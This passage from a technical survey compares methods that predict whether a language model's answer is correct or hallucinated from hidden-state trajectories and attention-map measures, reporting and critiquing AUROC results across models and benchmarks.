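In the two-layer example, the relative distances are 3/5 and 4/5 and the relative angles are 0 and 1, so the score is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.2. A second version, CoE-C, is meant to limit the effect of outliers. It treats each step as an arrow of length Mₗ and direction Aₗ, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result, which is 3.24 here.

The method uses no classifier or labels. A higher score is meant to indicate that the answer is more likely to be correct. This rule came from an experiment with Qwen2-7B-Instruct on mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. In all four areas, correct answers had longer detours between the first and last hidden states, with smaller angles between successive states. Wang and colleagues compared the detours to slow, deliberate thinking in people, then tested the scores on six datasets with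 seven models.

The rule has not held up well on other models. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, Chain-of-Embedding had an average AUROC of 0.61 across four models and six datasets. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found that the direction of the effect varies. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, CoE-R scored 0.73 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but 0.29 for Qwen3-8B, which means that wrong answers usually ranked above correct ones. Reversing the rule would give 0.71, but a user would need labelled answers to know whether to reverse it, and the method was meant to work without them. Zhao and colleagues also report weak results for single steps of reasoning.

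A simpler measure has the same problem. *D²HScore* (2025) averages the distance between hidden states in adjacent layers over the tokens that the last token attends to most. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states tended to move less for hallucinated answers than for correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. Furuya and Tanimura averaged almost the same distance over all the answer's tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same dataset, they got an AUROC of 0.38, which means that hidden states tended to move less for correct answers. The choice of tokens may explain the reversal, and so may differences in the model version or the prompts. Whatever the cause, hidden states don't consistently move less for wrong answers, even within this model family on this dataset.

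### Classifying the sequence of layer updates

Damirchi and colleagues began with hand-designed measures, including the length of each displacement, its rate of change, two kinds of curvature and the path length. They tested these measures on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Displacement length did best, but no measure worked consistently across datasets. All of these measures reduce a displacement to its size or an angle and discard its direction, so the researchers kept the whole vectors and trained a small network on them.

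Truth as a Trajectory takes as input a question followed by one candidate answer. It computes a displacement for every token at every layer and arranges them in a single sequence, with all the layers of the first token followed by all the layers of the second, and so on. A 50-token text in a 32-layer model gives 1,600 vectors. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes them one at a time and updates a running summary after each. The final summary has a fixed length, and a weighted sum of its entries gives the probability that the answer is correct.

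The main experiment used nine benchmarks of questions about science, everyday situations and short passages. The researchers trained the LSTM on one dataset and tested it on the other eight, and did the same with a linear probe on the middle layer. With Llama 3.1 8B and eight training sets, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 70.3% for the LSTM and 64.6% for the probe, and the LSTM was more accurate for every training set. On new questions from the training dataset, the probe was more accurate in three of the eight cases.

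The improvement seems to come from using more layers and tokens. After training on ARC-Challenge, the full method was 79.3% accurate on the other datasets. Restricting the LSTM's input to one layer reduced this to 70.4%, no better than the linear probe's 70.5%. Using all layers but only the last token gave 73.7%. A network that received every displacement but ignored their order reached 73.2%, so order accounts for part of the gain. Sharma and colleagues' coarser test had found almost no benefit from token order.

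Some of the results are hard to explain. The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge was right 96.9% of the time on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, while the classifier trained on BoolQ itself was right only 85.1% of the time. A different training set rarely works so much better than the matching one, and the way the researchers presented the candidate answers may have hinted at which were correct. Their main comparisons were with a linear probe, the language model's own choices and a fine-tuned version of the model. They did not include a text-only baseline among these, so the comparisons don't rule out cues in the wording.

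The answers also came from the datasets, not the model, so a classifier that recognises wrong options written by test designers may not recognise a model's own mistakes. The researchers leave self-generated reasoning to future work.

### Whether subtracting layers removes the words

Damirchi and colleagues use displacements because, they argue, information about particular words persists through the layers and dominates the hidden states, so a classifier trained on those states learns vocabulary. Subtracting one layer's hidden state from the next layer's should cancel this persistent information and leave only what changed between them.

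The subtraction does cancel anything constant. If "bank" contributes 5 to the first entry at every layer, and the states are (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 3), the displacements are (0, 1) and (0, 2), and the 5 has gone. But each layer calculates its update from the hidden state, which contains the word. A feedforward block that responds to "bank" adds a vector that depends on "bank", and this vector is part of the displacement. Displacements also add up:

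d₁ + d₂ + … + dₗ = hₗ − h₀

An LSTM can learn to keep running sums, so in principle it can reconstruct every hidden state apart from the starting point h₀. Subtraction can't remove word information, though it might make that information harder to use.

The researchers trained the same LSTM on raw hidden states and on displacements, which isolates the effect of subtracting. These are the accuracies on datasets that the LSTM had not seen in training. In the last four rows, which concern toxic language, the training data came from RealToxicityPrompts and the test data from ToxiGen, which has more implicit hostility and fewer telltale words.

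| Model and training data | Raw states | Displacements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenBookQA | 69.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxic language | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, toxic language | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture-of-experts), toxic language | 81.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, toxic language | 80.2% | 81.4% |

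Displacements were better in four of the seven comparisons, and the only large gain was on OpenBookQA. On new texts from the standard RealToxicityPrompts test, raw states were better in all four models, by 2.4 to 9.4 percentage points. This pattern fits the idea that subtraction discards some cues specific to the training data, possibly including vocabulary, but the benefit for new data was small and inconsistent. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to identify the input word from its displacements alone.

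*PARALLAX* also casts doubt on the value of differences between layers. It attributes the performance of DRIFT, its own layer-difference probe, mainly to the choice of upper layers.

### Progress and stability from token to token

Jiang and colleagues study reasoning that a model writes out itself. Their method, TRACED, follows the final-layer hidden state from one token to the next, so it measures movement across tokens and ignores the path through the layers. It has four steps:

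1. It rescales the hidden states so that distances reflect changes in the next-token scores. The length of a change v becomes ‖Uv‖, where U is the unembedding matrix.
2. Using labelled examples, it finds the eight directions in which correct reasoning varies most from token to token compared with incorrect reasoning. Each hidden state becomes eight numbers, zₜ.
3. It computes the net displacement per token, M = ‖z_T − z₀‖ / T, and the average curvature, K.
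4. It fits one bell-shaped distribution to the pairs (M, K) from correct answers and another to those from incorrect answers. It assigns a new answer to the distribution under which its pair is more probable.

The summary vector therefore has only two entries, but the method needs labels to choose the eight directions and fit the distributions. About 400 labelled answers were enough for stable results.

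The tests covered six datasets, with mathematics, science, social situations and the morals of fables. The table shows the average AUROC for each model.

| Model | TRACED | Linear probe | Chain-of-Embedding | Highest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
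| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

TRACED uses only two numbers, displacement and curvature, but it did better than the linear probe in 22 of the 24 combinations, by 0.03 on average. Using either number alone gave lower scores. On GSM8K with the DeepSeek model, for example, AUROC was 0.76 with displacement, 0.72 with curvature and 0.81 with both.

To handle new kinds of data, the researchers fitted a single pair of distributions to all the domains together, which did slightly worse than fitting each domain separately. Before moving a classifier from one domain to another, they shifted it by the difference between the two domains' average features. The shift recovered much of the performance lost in the move, but a user would need to collect a batch of answers from the new domain before judging any of them.

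Correct answers had high displacement and low curvature, while incorrect answers had the opposite pattern. Jiang and colleagues interpret the first pattern as progress and the second as hesitation. They also labelled parts of the reasoning as exploration, reflection or certainty, and found that incorrect reasoning moved from exploration back to reflection with a probability of 0.37, compared with 0.25 for correct reasoning. But curvature also rises when steps get shorter, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean sharp turns.

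Answer length is another possible explanation. The researchers found that net displacement grows roughly as T⁰·⁸² in correct reasoning and as T⁰·⁵³ in incorrect reasoning. M divides net displacement by T, so M falls as answers get longer. Doubling the length lowers it by about 12% in correct answers and 28% in incorrect ones. Longer answers from reasoning models are also wrong more often, so M could identify some errors simply because they come in long answers. None of the methods in the main comparison uses length. When the researchers grouped problems by the number of reasoning steps they require, AUROC for the DeepSeek model stayed between 0.75 and 0.78, which counts partly against this explanation. But answers to equally difficult problems can still differ greatly in length.

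The same doubt applies to an experiment where the researchers rescaled M and K and added M − K to the training reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 67.8% with the ordinary reward to 71.2%. A comparison with a reward for brevity would show whether the geometry caused the gain.

### Combining movement across tokens and layers

Furuya and Tanimura measure both kinds of movement for every token t and layer l of an answer:

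timeₜₗ = ‖hₜ,ₗ − hₜ₋₁,ₗ‖

layerₜₗ = ‖hₜ,ₗ − hₜ,ₗ₋₁‖

In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, both were usually larger in correct answers. The difference in movement across tokens extended over many of the higher layers, while the difference in movement across layers was concentrated at a few depths. The researchers therefore use movement across layers to decide which layers count, and movement across tokens as the signal. Their score, StALT, is

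StALT = average over t of Σₗ wₜₗ · timeₜₗ, with wₜ = softmax(layerₜ / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the layers with the most movement. Suppose a token moves by 1 in one layer and 3 in the next, and the distances from the previous token at those layers are 4 and 10. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the token contributes 9.3. The method needs no training and no labels, and a higher score is supposed to indicate a correct answer.

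In practice, the weighting selects a single layer for each token. On MATH-500, all five reasoning models had almost the same AUROC with τ = 1 as with τ close to zero, which gives all the weight to the layer with the largest movement. For Qwen3-1.7B, this selection raised AUROC to 0.78, from 0.72 with equal weights.

The researchers tested the score on five reasoning models and two ordinary ones. The table gives average AUROCs. "Brevity" ranks shorter answers as more likely to be correct.

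| Dataset | StALT, reasoning models | Brevity, reasoning models | CoE-R, reasoning models | StALT, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro, other named subjects | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

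Brevity did at least as well as StALT on every dataset, though StALT was ahead in some individual cases, such as science and engineering questions with Qwen3-4B, where it scored 0.79 and brevity 0.74. In a test with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, StALT also separated right from wrong answers of similar length, so it contains some information beyond length. But a user who wants only to detect errors could count tokens and get similar results without access to hidden states.

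StALT has no trained part, so how well it works on a new model depends on whether the same rule holds for that model. The rule held for the three Qwen3 models and less well for the other two reasoning models. For gpt-oss-20b, AUROC was 0.53 on the science and engineering questions. StALT's score was close to chance for the ordinary models, including one specialised in mathematics.

Furuya and Tanimura also replaced distances with cosine similarities, which depend only on direction. They conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, because the cosine version often had an AUROC below 0.5. But an AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative, and direction carries a strong signal on at least one dataset. The cosine version that compared successive tokens scored 0.16 for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, which becomes 0.84 when reversed, slightly above StALT's 0.81. On MATH-500 the reversed score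 would be 0.64, compared with 0.74 for StALT.

### Do the features tell recall from reasoning?

A model can answer a question by recalling a stored fact or by working the answer out. If the two processes produced different patterns in the hidden states, a summary vector could show which process the model used, even when both processes give correct answers.

Pandey and colleagues compared average turning angles across layers for 150 short prompts in five families, using GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Multi-step reasoning prompts had average angles of 0.71 to 0.83 radians, or 41° to 48°. Prompts that varied only the surface form, such as "cat" and "a cat", had angles of 0.27 to 0.31 radians. Analogies fell in between, at 0.54 to 0.61 radians. In networks with random weights, the families differed by less than 0.05 radians, so the differences depend on what the models learned.

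This control doesn't show that the models learned to process reasoning differently, because the families also differ in vocabulary, grammar and length, and a trained model could respond to those differences. The researchers also describe using the last content word's hidden state for single-word concepts but an average over tokens for longer prompts, which could change the angles. None of the five families consists of factual questions, so the experiment compares reasoning with rephrasing, not with recall. The reported angles need independent replication before anyone relies on them, because the caption of a figure about ambiguous words attributes one of its ratios to "mock data".

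Furuya and Tanimura compared StALT's performance across subjects. For the three larger Qwen3 models, it separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 on MMLU-Pro's science and engineering questions, but only 0.69 on subjects such as history, law and psychology. They suggest that the score tracks extended reasoning, which matters less when a question mainly requires knowledge. But the AUROC of brevity also fell, from 0.75 to 0.68, so part of the decline isn't specific to hidden states. The second group also included business and economics, where many questions involve calculation. The experiment measured how well StALT detects errors in each group, not whether it can identify the kind of process that produced a given answer.

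Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for separate components. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, which included puzzles about unfamiliar languages. At every layer, they measured the size of the hidden state and of the feedforward output, and the entropy of the attention weights. They then disabled the components that seemed to specialise in one task:

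| Components disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the damage was specific to the task. But with 30 prompts of each kind, a fall of 15 percentage points amounts to four or five answers. The researchers' summary, that recall happens in early layers and reasoning in later ones, doesn't match their list of specialised layers. In repeated tests on different parts of the data, the reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, while the recall layers included most of those from 3 to 15, as well as 17, 19 and 25. The abstract extends the conclusion to the Llama and Mistral families, but the paper describes experiments on only one Qwen model.

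### A prompt's category is not its solution method

All three studies classify each prompt by what it seems to require and assume that the model answered it that way, which can be wrong. Fartale and colleagues count "What is the capital of France?" as recall. Their reasoning questions include one that states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model can answer this question by remembering that Paris is in Europe, or by copying the only continent in the prompt. It may also have memorised the solution to a well-known mathematics problem, or work out a fact that it has never seen stated.

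Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used such categories to find a direction in the hidden states that separates reasoning questions from memory questions. They assigned some datasets entirely to one category and asked GPT-4o to rate the questions in MMLU-Pro from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning). A question's position along the direction had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's rating of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in a Mistral model. Because GPT-4o saw only the questions, this correlation shows that the direction tracks whether a question looks like a reasoning or memory question. Adding or subtracting the direction while the models ran improved their accuracy on both kinds of question, which shows that the direction affects the answers, but not that it switches a model between two processes.

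In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured how much of the separation between groups of prompts the text alone can explain. In a first comparison, prompt length distinguished mathematics problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then built a set of 400 prompts from four datasets, with similar lengths in both groups. Length now scored 0.66, but a text-only baseline that used word counts reached 0.991. A single direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B reached 1.00, so the hidden states added almost nothing beyond what the text provided.

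Further training by reinforcement learning also changed the direction. A direction fitted after this training still separated the groups perfectly, but its average cosine with the original was only 0.45. A detector that uses a fixed direction might therefore need refitting after each round of training.

Furuya and Tanimura ran a more informative experiment, which kept the questions the same and changed how the model was likely to answer them. They trained Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems and then tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily, as one would expect if the model had begun to recall solutions it previously had to work out. However, StALT also fell on GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy fell too. Memorised solutions can't explain that decline in StALT, because the GPQA-Diamond questions were not part of the training. The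 training may have changed the model's hidden states, or its style of writing, for every kind of question.

Turning on the model's thinking mode also had mixed effects. It raised StALT on the mathematics problems but lowered it on GPQA-Diamond, even though it improved accuracy there and nearly tripled the length of the answers. The researchers suggest that long answers to GPQA-Diamond questions mix reasoning with retrieving facts, which lowers the average over tokens. If so, a single StALT score for a whole answer isn't enough to tell whether the model reasoned, because the score also depends on how much else the model wrote.

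## Attention maps as graphs and ratios

Attention maps record part of what a hidden state leaves out, which is the tokens its information came from. An attention map is the matrix of one head's attention weights, with a row for each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 maps for every text. Researchers have reduced these maps to ratios, to eigenvalues and to distances between groups of tokens.

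### Attention to the source and to the answer

A model that summarises an article or answers a question about a passage can still contradict the text it was given. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested whether such errors are more likely when attention shifts from the supplied text to the model's own output. For each head and each new token, they compute

C = (total attention to the context) / N

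G = (total attention to the output so far) / (t − 1)

lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

where N is the number of context tokens and t − 1 the number of tokens generated so far.

The ratio compares average attention per token, not total attention. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on a 100-token article and 0.2 on ten generated tokens. C is 0.008 and G is 0.02, so the ratio is only 0.29. With the same split after 40 generated tokens, the ratio would be 0.62. The ratio can therefore change with the position in the answer even when the head divides its attention the same way. At the first token of an answer, there is no earlier output to attend to. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new language models, also uses these ratios and sets G to 0 in that case, which makes every head's ratio 1.

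Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and passed the averages (1,024 for Llama-2-7B-Chat) to logistic regression. The training data came from 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about documents. GPT-4o had marked any hallucinated parts of the summaries and answers. The table compares the ratios with hidden states from layer 28. Each cell gives the AUROC after training on questions, then the AUROC after training on summaries.

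| Test | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Marked spans, same task | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.83 |
| Marked spans, other task | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Eight-token windows, other task | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.58, 0.59 |

The windows are the more realistic test, because a detector in use isn't given the start and end of each error. On windows, the hidden states did better on the familiar task and the ratios did better on the unfamiliar one, although their score of 0.66 is weak.

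The researchers also used the ratios to choose between candidate texts. They had the model write eight versions of each eight-token chunk and kept the one the classifier rated most factual. This raised the share of correct summaries on XSum, a set of news articles the classifier had not been trained on, from 49.0% to 58.6%. Classifiers based on hidden states brought no improvement. An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, reached 59.0%, but it was trained on about 731,000 examples.

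The classifier can be reused on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads, through a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. The reused classifier, trained on questions and tested on marked spans in summaries, reached an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.840 for a classifier trained on the larger model itself.

### Eigenvalues of an attention map

A lookback ratio doesn't depend on which part of the source a head attends to. To keep more of the pattern, researchers treat an attention map as a weighted graph. Each token is a node, and each attention weight is the strength of a connection between two nodes. Graph theorists often summarise such a graph by the eigenvalues of a matrix. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix A if Av = λv for some nonzero vector v, so multiplying v by A only rescales it.

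Here is a map for three tokens:

| | Attention to token 1 | Attention to token 2 | Attention to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

No token attends to a later one, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The determinant of a triangular matrix like this is the product of its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues are the solutions of

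det(A − λI) = (1 − λ)(0.4 − λ)(0.3 − λ) = 0

where I is the identity matrix. They are 1, 0.4 and 0.3, which are the diagonal entries themselves. In other words, the eigenvalues of an ordinary language model's attention map are the weights that tokens put on themselves. Changing the last row to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) leaves all three eigenvalues unchanged, even though token 3 now draws mainly on token 1.

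This limits what an eigenvalue score can measure. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, proposed scores for detecting hallucinations from a single forward pass, without training. Their attention score is based on the logarithm of each map's determinant, added up over heads. For the map above, it is

log det A = ln 1 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.3 = −2.12

The score therefore measures only how strongly tokens attend to themselves. When the model that wrote an answer is unavailable, Sriramanan and colleagues run the finished text through a substitute model and use its internals. The score then describes how the substitute processes the text rather than how the original model produced it.

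LLM-Check's attention score did poorly in later tests. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, found AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.59 across three models and six datasets. When they trained logistic regression on the heads' log-determinants as separate features, the AUROCs rose to between 0.69 and 0.85. Self-attention weights do contain a signal, but it seems to differ from head to head, so a sum without learned weights loses it. InnerExpert, a detector for mixture-of-experts models, uses LLM-Check's scores alongside other features.

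### LapEigvals

Binkowski and colleagues' own method, LapEigvals, also takes into account how much attention each token receives. It replaces the attention map with a Laplacian, a matrix that graph theory uses to describe connections:

L = D − A

Here D is a diagonal matrix. Its entry for a token is the average attention that the token receives from itself and every later token. The average, unlike the total, doesn't automatically grow with the length of the text. L is still triangular, so its eigenvalues are again its diagonal entries, and the method needs no costly matrix calculation. For the three-token map, they are:

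| Token | Average attention received | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.60 | 1 | −0.40 |
| 2 | (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 / 1 = 0.30 | 0.3 | 0 |

A positive eigenvalue means that a token receives more attention, on average, than it gives to itself. The first token's eigenvalue is never positive, because that token can attend only to itself, and the last token's is always zero.

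Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian because it can reveal bottlenecks in a graph, and they suspected that hallucinations come from blocked information flow. But the eigenvalues of their version depend only on the attention map's diagonal and column averages. If token 3 attends to token 1 and token 4 attends equally strongly to token 2, swapping the two sources changes the route of the information but none of the eigenvalues. So the eigenvalues can't show whether a particular route is blocked.

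LapEigvals sorts each head's eigenvalues and keeps the k largest, where k is at most 100. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives up to 102,400 numbers per text. The method compresses them to 512 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and passes the result to logistic regression.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 on six question-answering datasets, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether the answers were correct. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

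| Dataset | LLM-Check attention score | Log-determinants by head | Largest self-attention weights | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| HaluEval | 0.589 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| NQ-Open | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.827 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.791 |
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.829 |

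LapEigvals had the highest score in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement is probably real, since five eigenvalues per head did better on TriviaQA than the 100 largest self-attention weights per head. But the researchers tried several values of k, reported the best result and describe no separate validation set, so the scores may be slightly too high. All the other methods in the comparison also use attention maps, so the results show that LapEigvals summarises attention better than the alternatives, but they don't show whether attention maps are more informative than hidden states or the words of the answer.

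The paper's preliminary evidence is weaker. On TriviaQA, the Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 91% of Llama 3.1 8B's heads, compared with 80% for the log-determinants. But the eigenvalue test treated each of the ten largest eigenvalues as a separate example, so it had ten times as much data per head, which made significant differences easier to find.

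Binkowski and colleagues also trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. When neither dataset was TruthfulQA, LapEigvals had an AUROC between 0.656 and 0.848 and beat the two other trained methods in all 20 combinations. A classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.818 on NQ-Open and 0.702 on CoQA. Classifiers trained on the other datasets scored only 0.522 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA, and a classifier trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.529 to 0.631 on the others. These scores may be low partly because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. A classifier also can't be used directly on a model with a different number of heads or layers.

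### How closely an answer is tied to its prompt

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, return to the question behind the lookback ratio, which is whether an answer draws on the supplied text. Their method, TOHA, measures how much it would cost to connect every token of the answer to the prompt. It processes each head's map in four steps:

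1. It turns attention into distance. If one token attends to another with weight w, the distance between them is 1 − w.
2. It sets all distances between prompt tokens to 0, so that the prompt acts as a single point.
3. It finds the shortest set of connections that links every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens.
4. It adds up the lengths of these connections and divides by the number of answer tokens.

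Suppose token 1 in the three-token map is the prompt and tokens 2 and 3 are the answer. The distance from token 2 to the prompt is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Token 3 is 0.8 from the prompt but only 0.5 from token 2, so the shortest set of connections links token 3 to the prompt through token 2. The total distance is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, or 0.45 per answer token. A score of 0 would mean that every answer token was connected to the prompt by attention weights of 1.

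The total is a topological measure because it also describes how separate parts of the graph merge. If we raise a distance threshold from 0 and join any two tokens closer than the threshold, token 2 joins the prompt at 0.4 and token 3 joins them at 0.5. These thresholds add up to the same total, 0.9.

Because not every head is useful, TOHA uses 100 labelled answers to rank the heads by how much higher their scores are for hallucinated answers than for grounded ones. It then averages the scores of the best heads, up to ten. Bazarova and colleagues call the method training-free because it fits no weights, but choosing the heads still requires labels. Performance changed little when they used only 50 labelled answers.

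The table shows results for answering questions about supplied documents. The first number in each cell is the AUROC for TOHA, and the second is the AUROC for maximum entropy, an uncertainty measure based on the model's output probabilities.

| Model | MS MARCO | CoQA | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.89 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.73 | not tested |
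| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not tested | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.60 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not tested | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.47 | not tested |

TOHA was usually better, often by a wide margin. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with further answers from the same model, did better than TOHA on CoQA for two of the five models when it had 20 extra answers. It scored 0.95 for one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, but needed far more computation. LLM-Check's attention score was again near chance, between 0.44 and 0.61 across all the question-answering and summarisation tests.

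The very high scores on SQuAD and CoQA may be partly due to how the researchers chose the test cases. They labelled an answer as grounded if it matched the reference answer exactly, and as hallucinated if it had little overlap with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. They left out the answers in between. SQuAD's reference answers are phrases from the passage, so its grounded answers are mostly literal copies. A measure that detects copying would separate these two groups more easily than true and false answers worded differently from the passage. On MS MARCO, where answers are longer and people marked the errors, TOHA scored between 0.65 and 0.76.

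Many of the heads that TOHA selected were among each model's 25 strongest copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and reproduce what followed it. Averaging over just the four strongest copying heads, which requires no hallucination labels, gave an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B on CoQA and 0.77 for Mistral-7B.

In hallucinated answers, these heads often attended strongly to the first token of the text, as copying heads do by default when there is nothing to copy. This can explain the higher scores for hallucinations only if the heads attend even more strongly to the source when an answer is grounded. The first token is normally part of the prompt, so strong attention to it should by itself shorten the connections and lower the score.

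Bazarova and colleagues also compared TOHA with lookback ratios, using the same procedure to select heads. For Llama-2-7B, TOHA scored 0.90 on CoQA and the ratios 0.76. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.71. TOHA's measure worked better under this procedure, which averages a few heads. Chuang and colleagues instead trained a classifier that could give every head its own weight, so the comparison may understate how well the ratios can perform.

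### Four measures of a proof

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, uses attention graphs for a different task, which is to separate valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones. The method averages the maps of all heads in a layer and makes the connections run both ways:

W = (A + Aᵀ) / 2, L = D − W

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and D contains the sum of each row of W. For the three-token map, the connection strengths are 0.3 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.1 between tokens 1 and 3, and 0.25 between tokens 2 and 3. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.47 and 0.83. They are no longer the diagonal entries, because L is not triangular, and they depend on the whole pattern of connections. Self-attention cancels out when W is subtracted from D, so this Laplacian ignores the very weights that determine LLM-Check's attention score.

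Each eigenvalue has an eigenvector, which here is a pattern of values over the tokens. The larger the eigenvalue, the more the pattern changes between strongly connected tokens. The hidden states in a layer are a sum of these patterns, just as a sound is a sum of low and high frequencies. Let pₘ be the share of the hidden states' total squared size that comes from pattern m. The table lists Noël's four measures and their values for the three-token map, using hidden states with a single entry each.

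| Measure | Definition | Hidden states 1, 1, 4 | Hidden states 1, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (Fiedler value) | Second-smallest eigenvalue of L | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| High-frequency energy | Sum of pₘ over the upper half of the patterns | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pₘ ln pₘ | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Smoothness | 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / (λₘₐₓ Σ‖hᵢ‖²) | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Here wᵢⱼ is the connection strength between two tokens, with each pair counted once, and λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue. With only three patterns, only the last one counts as high-frequency in this example. In each column, one token differs from the other two. Token 2 has stronger connections than token 3, so an unusual value at token 2 produces more high-frequency energy and less smoothness. Connectivity is the only one of the four that depends on attention alone.

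Noël tested the measures on 454 formal proofs of competition problems, written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models wrote the 300 that Lean rejected. Seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters took the finished proofs as input, so the measures describe how a model processes a proof, not how it produces one.

The separation was large in every model. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

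| Model | Measure with the largest effect | Size of d | Accuracy, single test set | Accuracy, nested cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Connectivity, layer 0 | 3.02 | 78.0% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | High-frequency energy, layer 11 | 2.97 | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High-frequency energy, layer 30 | 3.00 | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Spectral entropy, layer 0 | 2.93 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
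| Qwen2.5-7B | High-frequency energy, layer 26 | 2.43 | 80.2% | 85.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, layer 25 | 3.30 | 75.8% | 84.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness, layer 26 | 2.09 | 73.6% | 83.9% |

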